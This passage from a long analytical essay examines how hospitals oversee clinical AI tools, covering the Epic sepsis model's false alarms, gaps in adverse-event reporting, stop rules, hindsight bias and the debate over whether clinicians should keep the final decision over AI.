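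Systems-theoretic analysis, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst diagrams who controls what and which feedback each of them receives, then asks when an action would be unsafe because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for too long. In the discharge case, signing a draft that contains a wrong expansion is unsafe, and the doctor may sign because she believes the model simply copied her notes.

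The diagram would show that nobody tells the doctor afterwards when an expansion was wrong, so she has no reason to change how she reads. It would also show that managers who see only the 83% edit rate receive misleading feedback. Neither problem depends on any particular child, and a root cause analysis could easily miss both. But the diagram contains no rates, so it can't show whether wrong expansions occur once a day or once a year. It also takes skill and time to draw well.

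A hospital could reasonably use failure mode analysis on every tool before launch and save the diagram for tools that act quickly or involve several departments. With either method, the hospital should replace guesses about how often human reviewers catch errors with measured rates as soon as it has them.

### False alarms and the Epic sepsis model

The discharge errors went uncorrected because they looked plausible. Warnings, by contrast, can fail because repeated false alarms cause alert fatigue. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis score that hundreds of US hospitals adopted.

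*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The score passed the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms. It also missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly, the patients an alert could have helped most.

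Acting early would have taken staff even more work. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, clinicians who reassessed patients whenever the score passed the threshold would have had to evaluate 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours. At ten minutes each, that is about 18 hours. If staff tired of this and properly checked only half of the flagged patients, the share of sepsis cases found with the tool's help would drop from 33% to about 17%.

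Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and that its system had helped save thousands of lives. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins.

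The validation study measured only the score, so it does not show how many correct alerts clinicians ignored. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* supports the concern. It covers a different sepsis alert and reports that an earlier version produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For the next version, the hospital chose a threshold to limit alert fatigue, accepting that the alert would find 76% of cases instead of the planned 80%.

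*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because nurses said there were too many. This was three to four weeks after the university admitted its first COVID-19 patient, and before the validation study appeared. Data from the 24 hospitals support the nurses' complaint. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Wong and colleagues did not assess whether the extra alerts were correct, but even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward with too few staff to answer them.

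University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a study in which the sepsis score did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The first version of the tool used antibiotics as an input. If a physician suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, her order could raise the score, which would then appear to confirm her suspicion. An investigator who counted such an alert as good advice that the physician had followed would be wrong, because she had acted before the alert.

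Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions at four US health systems, which had each tuned the new one to their own patients. With the thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

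Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden, but this can create a new failure. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local tuning, at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they judged each prediction separately, they found about 24 false alerts for every true one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.62 at separating patients who would soon develop sepsis from the rest. The score fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, probably because an early false alarm muted a later, correct warning about the same patient. A locally tuned version might do better, but a hospital should test its muting rule on its own data before relying on it.

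### What adverse-event reports leave out

The main US database of medical device problems is the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events to it, and clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) states that the FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. It argues that researchers had not yet examined MAUDE closely enough to know how well it captures their problems. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) published a protocol for a systematic review of adverse event reports about AI devices, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*.

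A MAUDE report includes the device, its manufacturer, the dates and the type of event (malfunction, injury, death or "other"). It also has free-text fields for a short description of the incident and for the manufacturer's comments, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. A reporter could use these fields to describe what the AI recommended and how the clinician responded, but the report has no separate field for either.

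Researchers can lose even more detail when they classify the reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted reports into 27 broad categories of device problem, including one for software, and noted which categories appeared in each device's reports. This can show that a product has had software problems, but not whether a clinician followed a wrong output, caught it or never saw it.

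Several obstacles make informative reports less likely. As with monitoring, the manufacturer and the hospital each hold only part of the record. A wrong answer may not look like a malfunction, because people expect even an accurate tool to make some mistakes. Clinicians may also hesitate to write down that they approved a wrong answer. Reports about software that falls outside device regulation, as some decision-support tools do, may never enter the database.

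MAUDE can't be used to calculate event rates either. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that the database contains incomplete and inaccurate descriptions, and that underreporting makes it impossible to estimate how common any type of event is. A product with 50 reports may be more dangerous than one with five, or it may be more widely used, or used in hospitals that report more conscientiously.

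In an invented example, a report reads, "Software did not flag a brain bleed. Device performed as specified." The report does not show whether the radiologist found the bleed herself or missed it too, so readers cannot tell whether her review worked. The table lists the fields that would make such a report useful. A hospital that already keeps records of clinicians' interactions with its AI tools could fill in several of them automatically.

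| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Problem missed by both |
| What the software showed | No mark on the scan, version 4.1, visible before the radiologist began |
| The clinician's first opinion | Not recorded |
| The clinician's response | Reported the scan as clear |
| Working conditions | One radiologist on duty at 03:20, with 14 scans waiting |
| How the error came to light | Second scan next morning, after the patient became confused |
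| Whether a colleague could have found it | Two of three radiologists found the bleed without knowing the outcome |
| Similar cases | Three more faint bleeds in a search of 500 earlier scans |
| Harm and action taken | Surgery delayed by six hours, second reader added at night |

### Escalation routes and stop rules

A hospital can also learn from the confusion that surrounds a new tool, even if no patient is harmed. Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, did this at George Eliot Hospital, a district hospital in Nuneaton, England. National Health Service (NHS) standards already require hospitals to identify hazards and write a safety case for such tools, but Adesuyi and colleagues argue that these standards offer limited help in deciding whether to go live. They drew on two deployments, one for detecting fractures and one for supporting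 prostate MRI, and turned the gaps they found into a 46-item checklist.

In the fracture deployment, staff had no clear way to escalate a disagreement with the AI. Adesuyi and colleagues also noted automation bias in borderline cases and staff confidence that varied from shift to shift. Across the deployments, the hospital lacked criteria for suspending a tool. The researchers then scored how much of each part of the checklist had been in place at the start. The table shows four of the eight parts.

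| Part of the checklist | Fracture detection | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Clinical safety and accountability | 86% | 71% |
| Workforce readiness and human factors | 60% | 40% |
| Monitoring, evaluation and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

The hospital was best prepared to protect data and least prepared to notice when a tool had gone wrong. The same pattern is plausible at other hospitals, but the study can't establish it. Adesuyi and colleagues applied the checklist to the two deployments that had inspired it, and the raters knew both projects well and did not score them independently. Adesuyi and colleagues present the checklist as an aid to discussion and set no minimum score. We don't yet know whether hospitals that use it have fewer failures.

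An escalation route must work during an ordinary night shift. For the fracture software, the rule could be that a nurse who disagrees with a "no fracture" result asks the duty radiologist to read the X-ray before the patient goes home. It should also cover what happens if the radiologist doesn't answer within 20 minutes. Without such a rule, a junior staff member who notices an error may still let the patient leave.

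### Hindsight and blame

Once people know that a patient came to harm, they tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. This hindsight bias is especially strong when an investigator sees the incorrect sentence highlighted, while the doctor saw it among 40 others. The best protection is to give the same draft to several colleagues, mixed with ordinary drafts and without revealing the outcome, and see how many notice the error.

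The discharge trial already provides part of such a test. Doctors in the trial missed 16 of 22 wrong expansions, so a doctor who missed one did what most of her colleagues would have done. Disciplining or retraining only her would leave the next patient at the same risk. Doctors missed unsupported additions less often, but they still missed four, and one miss is weak evidence of carelessness.

Investigators should apply the same caution to rejected warnings. At Michigan, about seven in eight hospital stays flagged by the first version of Epic's sepsis model did not involve sepsis. An alert that a physician dismissed may therefore look like a clear warning only because the patient turned out to have sepsis. Investigators should ask whether anything about the patient made that alert more credible than the others, and how many alerts the physician had already answered that day.

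A fair process still allows for individual responsibility. A physician who signs drafts without opening them, despite having the time and knowing the risk, behaves differently from one who reads a draft and misses a plausible error. The investigator should judge that behaviour the same way whether or not the patient was harmed. If punishment depends on the outcome, staff will learn to hide near misses.

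### Turning a finding into a change

The right change depends on why the review failed. If the model expands ambiguous abbreviations wrongly, the simplest fix is to make the tool leave them as the doctor wrote them or use a list of local meanings. This is better than asking doctors to be more vigilant, because it prevents the error instead of relying on someone to catch it.

If doctors can recognise the error but miss it, the hospital should change the workflow. The screen could show the original abbreviation beside its expansion whenever the abbreviation has more than one possible meaning. Doctors shouldn't have to confirm every expansion, because most would be correct and the confirmations would soon become as easy to ignore as the sepsis alerts. After the change, the hospital should compare drafts with final records again to see whether the catch rate has improved.

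Some findings call for a stopping threshold. Suppose the hospital audits 200 expansions in final records each month and accepts that 1% may be wrong. It could suspend the feature whenever an audit finds six or more errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the hospital would expect two errors per audit, and chance would trigger a suspension in only about 2% of months. If the true rate were 5%, the audit would trigger a suspension in more than 90% of months.

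A stopping rule for a sepsis alert needs more care, because turning the alert off also removes correct warnings. A change in the number of alerts could trigger an urgent review instead of an automatic shutdown. In the data from 24 hospitals, the share of patients with a daily alert rose from 9% to 21% by the fourth week after the first COVID-19 case. A rule requiring a review when this share doubled would have taken effect at about the time Michigan's nurses persuaded the university to pause the alerts, and it would also have worked at a hospital where nobody complained. The rule should specify who can pause the tool at night, which checks replace it and what evidence the hospital needs before switching it back on.

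## The case for and against the clinician as final judge

Investigations and audits can improve a clinician's review, but they don't settle whether a clinician should have the last word. The American Medical Association thinks clinicians should. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla take the opposite view in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They predict that AI alone will outperform both physicians and physicians with AI at "cognitive" work such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease.

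The case for keeping clinicians central has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI tools make errors.
2. Clinicians can detect enough of those errors.
3. Clinicians know things about the patient that the tool does not.
4. Treatment choices involve values, and someone has to answer for them.
5. Therefore, a clinician should make the final decision.

### AI tools make errors

Neither side denies that medical AI can fail when used in a new hospital. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

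But physicians make errors too, so the premise does not settle who should check whom. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives some of the figures behind the *JAMA* essay. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On these figures, having the software check the physicians would make as much sense as the reverse.

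A reviewer is useful if she makes different errors from the software, even if she makes more of them. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a Max Planck Institute study of written cases in which humans and AI made systematically different errors, and groups combining the two gave the most accurate diagnoses. This is good evidence for using both, but pooling opinions in a group differs from letting one clinician overrule the software.

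### Clinicians can detect enough of them

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, an approach borrowed from engineering. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this a "fragile assumption" in their *BMJ* analysis. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and under this approach they must also find mistakes made by software whose workings they can't see. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the approach moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

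That argument makes two independent claims, one about how often clinicians catch errors and one about whether it is fair to hold them liable for those they miss. Holding them liable might be unfair even if they caught 90% of errors. Making developers liable instead would not automatically lead clinicians to catch more, although it would give developers a stronger reason to make errors easy to see.

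The *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues goes further, describing human review as "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection. They argue that clinicians lack the time for it, that AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They propose treating the AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability to the organisations that design and deploy them.

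The viewpoint draws on political and social theory and does not measure how many errors clinicians catch. Its point about inequities is convincing and supports adding the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. But "symbolic" is too strong as a general description of clinicians' review. In the trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries, doctors caught most of the unsupported additions, although they missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

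Evidence from live radiology is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied software that flags possible pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but patients die of so many causes that a moderate number of missed clots could go undetected in the death rate.

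The study also followed up cases in which radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not found. In 54% of the later scans, taken within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared a real clot. A panel would have to reread the original scans to find out.

One reply to the critics is that poor conditions for review should be improved. Duke Health takes this view in its summary of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, which it applies from a tool's purchase to its retirement. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, agree that vigilance is unreliable and suggest designs to support it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describes a proposal for organisations to take on more of the burden by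 giving doctors checklists and simulation training, tracking outcomes and telling doctors where AI has helped or failed.

The reply is partly right, because clinicians who fail with four seconds per case might succeed with two minutes. However, good conditions for checking become harder to justify as software improves. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 70% of errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 checks take about 33 hours and catch 14 errors, or 2.4 hours for each error caught. If only 0.2% are wrong, catching each error takes about 24 hours. That much time may be worthwhile to catch an error about a brain bleed, but probably not a misspelt street name.

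### Price's proposal for care without a reviewer

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), the law professor Nicholson Price doubts that better conditions will be enough. He divides oversight among national bodies such as the FDA, hospitals and individual clinicians, and argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for their large share. As long as clinicians remain in the loop, he wants hospitals to define their role exactly. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy, and a clinician may be good at one but have no time for the other.

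Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to eventually evaluate some tools for use with little clinician oversight, including in places with limited medical expertise. Experts would then check random samples of the output. Such tools would lie beyond the delegation boundary on Liu and Liu's scale of autonomy.

His best argument concerns places that are short of clinicians. If software does an ophthalmologist's job but an ophthalmologist must confirm every answer, he told Michigan Law, "you just lost the value of the tool". Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes need an eye check, 100 of them have sight-threatening disease, and software detects 85 of those cases. If confirmation is required and the only ophthalmologist within reach has time to confirm results for 200 people, the programme would reach a fifth of the patients and find about 17 cases instead of 85. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly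 consider oversight that depends on constant human availability unrealistic, and possibly riskier, in low- and middle-income countries.

The shortage would remain without the reviewer, since someone still has to treat the 85 patients and examine the healthy people whom the software refers by mistake. The software may also work less well in these places, as the pneumonia example shows. A fair evaluation would therefore test the software with patients and equipment from the clinics that would use it, and compare it with the care those patients now receive, which may be no eye check at all.

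Spot checks can show that a tool is getting worse, but they do little for the individual patient. Reviewing 1% of outputs finds only about 1% of the dangerous mistakes, often after someone has acted on them. The findings also have to reach other hospitals. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors often go unnoticed, and that hospitals that do notice them have no obvious way to share the information.

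Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones, while their skills decline for lack of practice. This is a reasonable concern about training, but they do not measure it. They also calculate that covering all diagnoses would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers. This is little obstacle to Price's proposal, which is to allow independent use of particular tools rather than to cover all of medicine.

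### Whether clinicians lower the accuracy of stronger AI

Much of this dispute goes back to *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most research on language models. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

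| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Humans with AI against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Humans with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where humans alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. People classified bird images with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

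In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results are therefore directly relevant to the clinician as final judge, but provide little evidence about other ways to divide the work. The comparison is also strict, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its clinicians or its software will do better.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis by the same team, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and AI agents update it automatically. People did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this analysis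 was exploratory. The agreement with the earlier result is striking because the two sets of studies barely overlap. However, most of the new papers do not test the AI alone, and the results are not specific to medicine.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading. It reanalysed the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis and argues that most of the experiments gave too little attention to human learning. This objection is serious because people can't learn when to distrust advice if they never find out when it was wrong. But clinicians often don't find out either, so experiments without feedback may resemble ordinary practice more than the objection implies.

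Clinical studies mostly point the same way for diagnosis. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone in all six and worse than the AI alone in all six. The size of the loss is hard to translate into harm, because the study scored stated probabilities:

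score = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of disease, and *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. For a patient with the disease, a clinician's estimate of 70% scores 0.91 and a software estimate of 95% scores 0.998, but both might lead to the same treatment.

The gap between software alone and physicians using it was much wider in *RareLens* (2026), which tested software for rare diseases from end to end. The software alone succeeded fully in 21.3% of cases, physicians who used it in 10.0% and unaided physicians in 0.8%. Physicians did far better with the software than without it, but they succeeded less than half as often as the software alone. By contrast, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between assisted physicians and AI alone. Its interval was so wide that assisted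 physicians' odds of success could have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high.

There is less evidence on treatment decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed cases better than physicians without it, but took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues' trial, which scored diagnoses and next steps, had a similar result.

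Writing for patients and families may be different. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of scores were 4 or higher when physicians had revised an AI draft, compared with 64.6% for physicians alone and 53.3% for AI alone. The study used invented scenarios at one centre, but its result is consistent with the 2024 meta-analysis, in which humans and AI together did better at creating content than at choosing between options.

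Two reviews of clinical research support a cautious version of the critics' claim. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which covers 52 studies, found that clinicians working with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone, and that junior clinicians gain more from AI than senior ones. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using language models did not always outperform the models alone, and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

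Clinicians may lower accuracy by giving good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would prevent many unjustified overrides, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

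These studies make it likely that giving a clinician the final say over a more accurate AI lowers average accuracy when the diagnosis is made from a fixed set of images or facts. They do not show that patients would be healthier without the clinician. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to the *JAMA* essay that better scores on the steps of care often do not lead to better outcomes. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which the AI improved records but had no clear effect on treatment failure.

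The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Two co-authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, also have a financial interest in the outcome, because Neal runs the health company Curai Health and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. One of the essay's examples did involve real patients. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial cannot show whether a clinician's review of each adjustment would have helped or hindered.

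### Clinicians know things that the tool does not

A written test case already contains the facts that someone considered relevant. At work, a clinician may also know that the patient cannot afford a drug, lives alone or looks much worse than yesterday. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gives an example of how such knowledge affects scores. Nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of guideline recommendations unaided and 70.0% after they saw AI suggestions. They often chose to leave out some suggestions. In practice, physicians spread tests over several visits and avoid referrals that are unlikely to help, whereas software can easily list every possible test.

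A score based on guidelines counts it as a failure when a physician sensibly leaves out a test, so it can exaggerate the advantage of AI alone. But the physicians' omissions may not have been sensible. To find out, researchers would need to ask why a physician left out each test, and have experts who know the patient's circumstances judge the reason.

Toma and Yusupov argue more generally that software trained on populations cannot give the certainty that a decision about one patient needs. They give the example of a pneumonia detector that finds 95% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. If 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it will flag about 48 of them and 95 others, so only about a third of its warnings will be right. A clinician can do better only if she has further information, such as whether the patient has a fever or cough. Without it she faces the same uncertainty,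 and her own experience also comes from other patients.

Khosravi and Huo's data allow a rough test of whether patient history helps clinicians who use AI. In the chest X-ray studies, assisted clinicians scored 0.018 and 0.025 points below the AI without the history, and still scored 0.014 and 0.016 points below it with the history. The history may have helped, but the improvement is small enough to be chance. Reading an X-ray also depends less on a patient's circumstances than deciding about surgery does.

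Even where clinicians know more than the software, they could add what they know to the record and let the software decide. This has its own risk. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that what clinicians tell an AI can make its advice better or worse. Clinicians' extra knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to involve them than to give them the final decision. To justify giving them the final decision, researchers would have to show that some relevant knowledge is hard to put into words, or that clinicians weigh the same facts better than software does.

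### Treatment choices involve values and accountability

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman think clinicians should keep making treatment decisions, however accurate AI diagnosis becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports their October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they argue that no "correct" answer settles that choice. Real patients often have several illnesses, or goals that the trials behind a guideline did not measure. Good doctors therefore sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, "and someone must answer for that deviation".

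Dr Parker's patient with the lung clot shows why more accurate software would not refute this position. Even if it could calculate the patient's exact chances of a fatal clot and a serious bleed, someone would still have to decide how much his fear of bleeding should count.

One objection to making the clinician the final judge is that the values at stake are the patient's. A patient who understands the risks could choose with the software's help and without a clinician's approval. Parsons and Rodman expect doctors to work with patients on hard choices, and many patients are too ill or frightened to decide alone. These are good reasons to offer every patient a clinician, but weaker reasons to let the clinician overrule a patient who has already decided.

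They also believe that a clinician who is accountable for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. Personal risk can also distort judgement, as when the endocrinologist in the thyroid nodule example considers a biopsy to protect herself. Their commentary does not establish whether accountability improves decisions overall, which is an empirical question.

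Their position also doesn't defend the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement. They say that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in its outcome. A physician who signs prepared orders without reading them would be liable for them but would not own them in this sense.

The line between diagnosis and treatment is also less clear than the argument suggests, because diagnosis involves values too. A screening programme that lowers its threshold for recalling women finds more cancers but causes more needless biopsies, and choosing the threshold means weighing one against the other. A committee that includes patients could set that threshold openly for everyone. Individual clinicians are more clearly needed when the right balance differs between patients.

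### Three claims that need different evidence

People who defend the clinician as final judge may mean that clinicians improve accuracy, that they prevent rare disasters, or that they should make the choices that depend on values. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

| Claim | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Clinicians improve accuracy | In live care, AI alone makes better decisions than clinicians with AI, and patients do at least as well |
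| Clinicians prevent rare disasters | Clinicians miss most dangerous errors, or cause as many by overriding good advice |
| Clinicians should own value-laden choices | Without a clinician's decision, treatment fits patients' goals equally well and patients can still hold someone to account |

A numerical example shows the difference between accuracy and safety. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, four of them dangerous. A clinician catches three of the dangerous errors and 40 of the minor ones, but makes 100 new errors by overriding good advice. The table counts each dangerous error as 100 minor ones.

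| | Minor errors | Dangerous errors | All errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 196 | 4 | 200 | 596 |
| With the clinician, if her new errors are all minor | 256 | 1 | 257 | 356 |
| With the clinician, if three of her new errors are dangerous | 253 | 4 | 257 | 653 |

The clinician lowers accuracy in both of the last two rows, but in one of them she prevents a great deal of harm. The meta-analyses measure average performance, which doesn't distinguish these cases. Defenders of clinical review would need to show, with planted errors or simulations, that clinicians catch the dangerous mistakes in particular, and they would need to count the dangerous mistakes that clinicians introduce. Critics would need to show that something else, such as a dose limit in the pharmacy's software, stops the same errors. Such a limit isn't affected by fatigue, but it works only for dangers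 that someone foresaw.

To make their case on accuracy, critics of giving clinicians the final say most need trials in live care that compare AI alone with AI plus a clinician. These trials could begin with tasks where a mistake does little harm or is easy to reverse, and measure patients' outcomes as well as decisions. Defenders would need to identify tasks in which the clinician and the AI together do better than either alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant comparison is between physicians with AI and physicians without it. That comparison is enough for a hospital that must keep a physician in charge, but it cannot show whether the requirement is wise, because it leaves out AI alone.

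Khosravi and Huo propose a cheaper way to make both comparisons once a tool is in use. For a random share of cases, the hospital would also obtain the decision a clinician would have made alone, the decision the AI would have made alone, or both. It would collect more of these extra assessments for cases whose results are hard to predict, for the comparison that is harder to settle, and where assessments cost less. It would then reweight the results to correct for this uneven sampling. The hospital would keep the combined workflow only if it clearly outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

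In medicine, this method can show what a clinician would have decided without AI, but not all the consequences of that decision. A second radiologist can read the same scan unaided, but the patient receives only one treatment. This hardly matters when a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis, but evaluating treatment choices still requires a randomised trial.

The claim that a human ought to answer for a medical decision is partly moral, so no experiment can prove it, but researchers can test the reasons people give for it. Before treatment, patients could record what matters most to them, such as living longer, avoiding pain or staying at home. Researchers could then randomly assign them to decide with a clinician, with an AI, or with an AI and, on request, a clinician, and months later measure how well the treatment fitted those goals, how many patients regretted it, and whether those who came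 to harm could get an explanation and redress.
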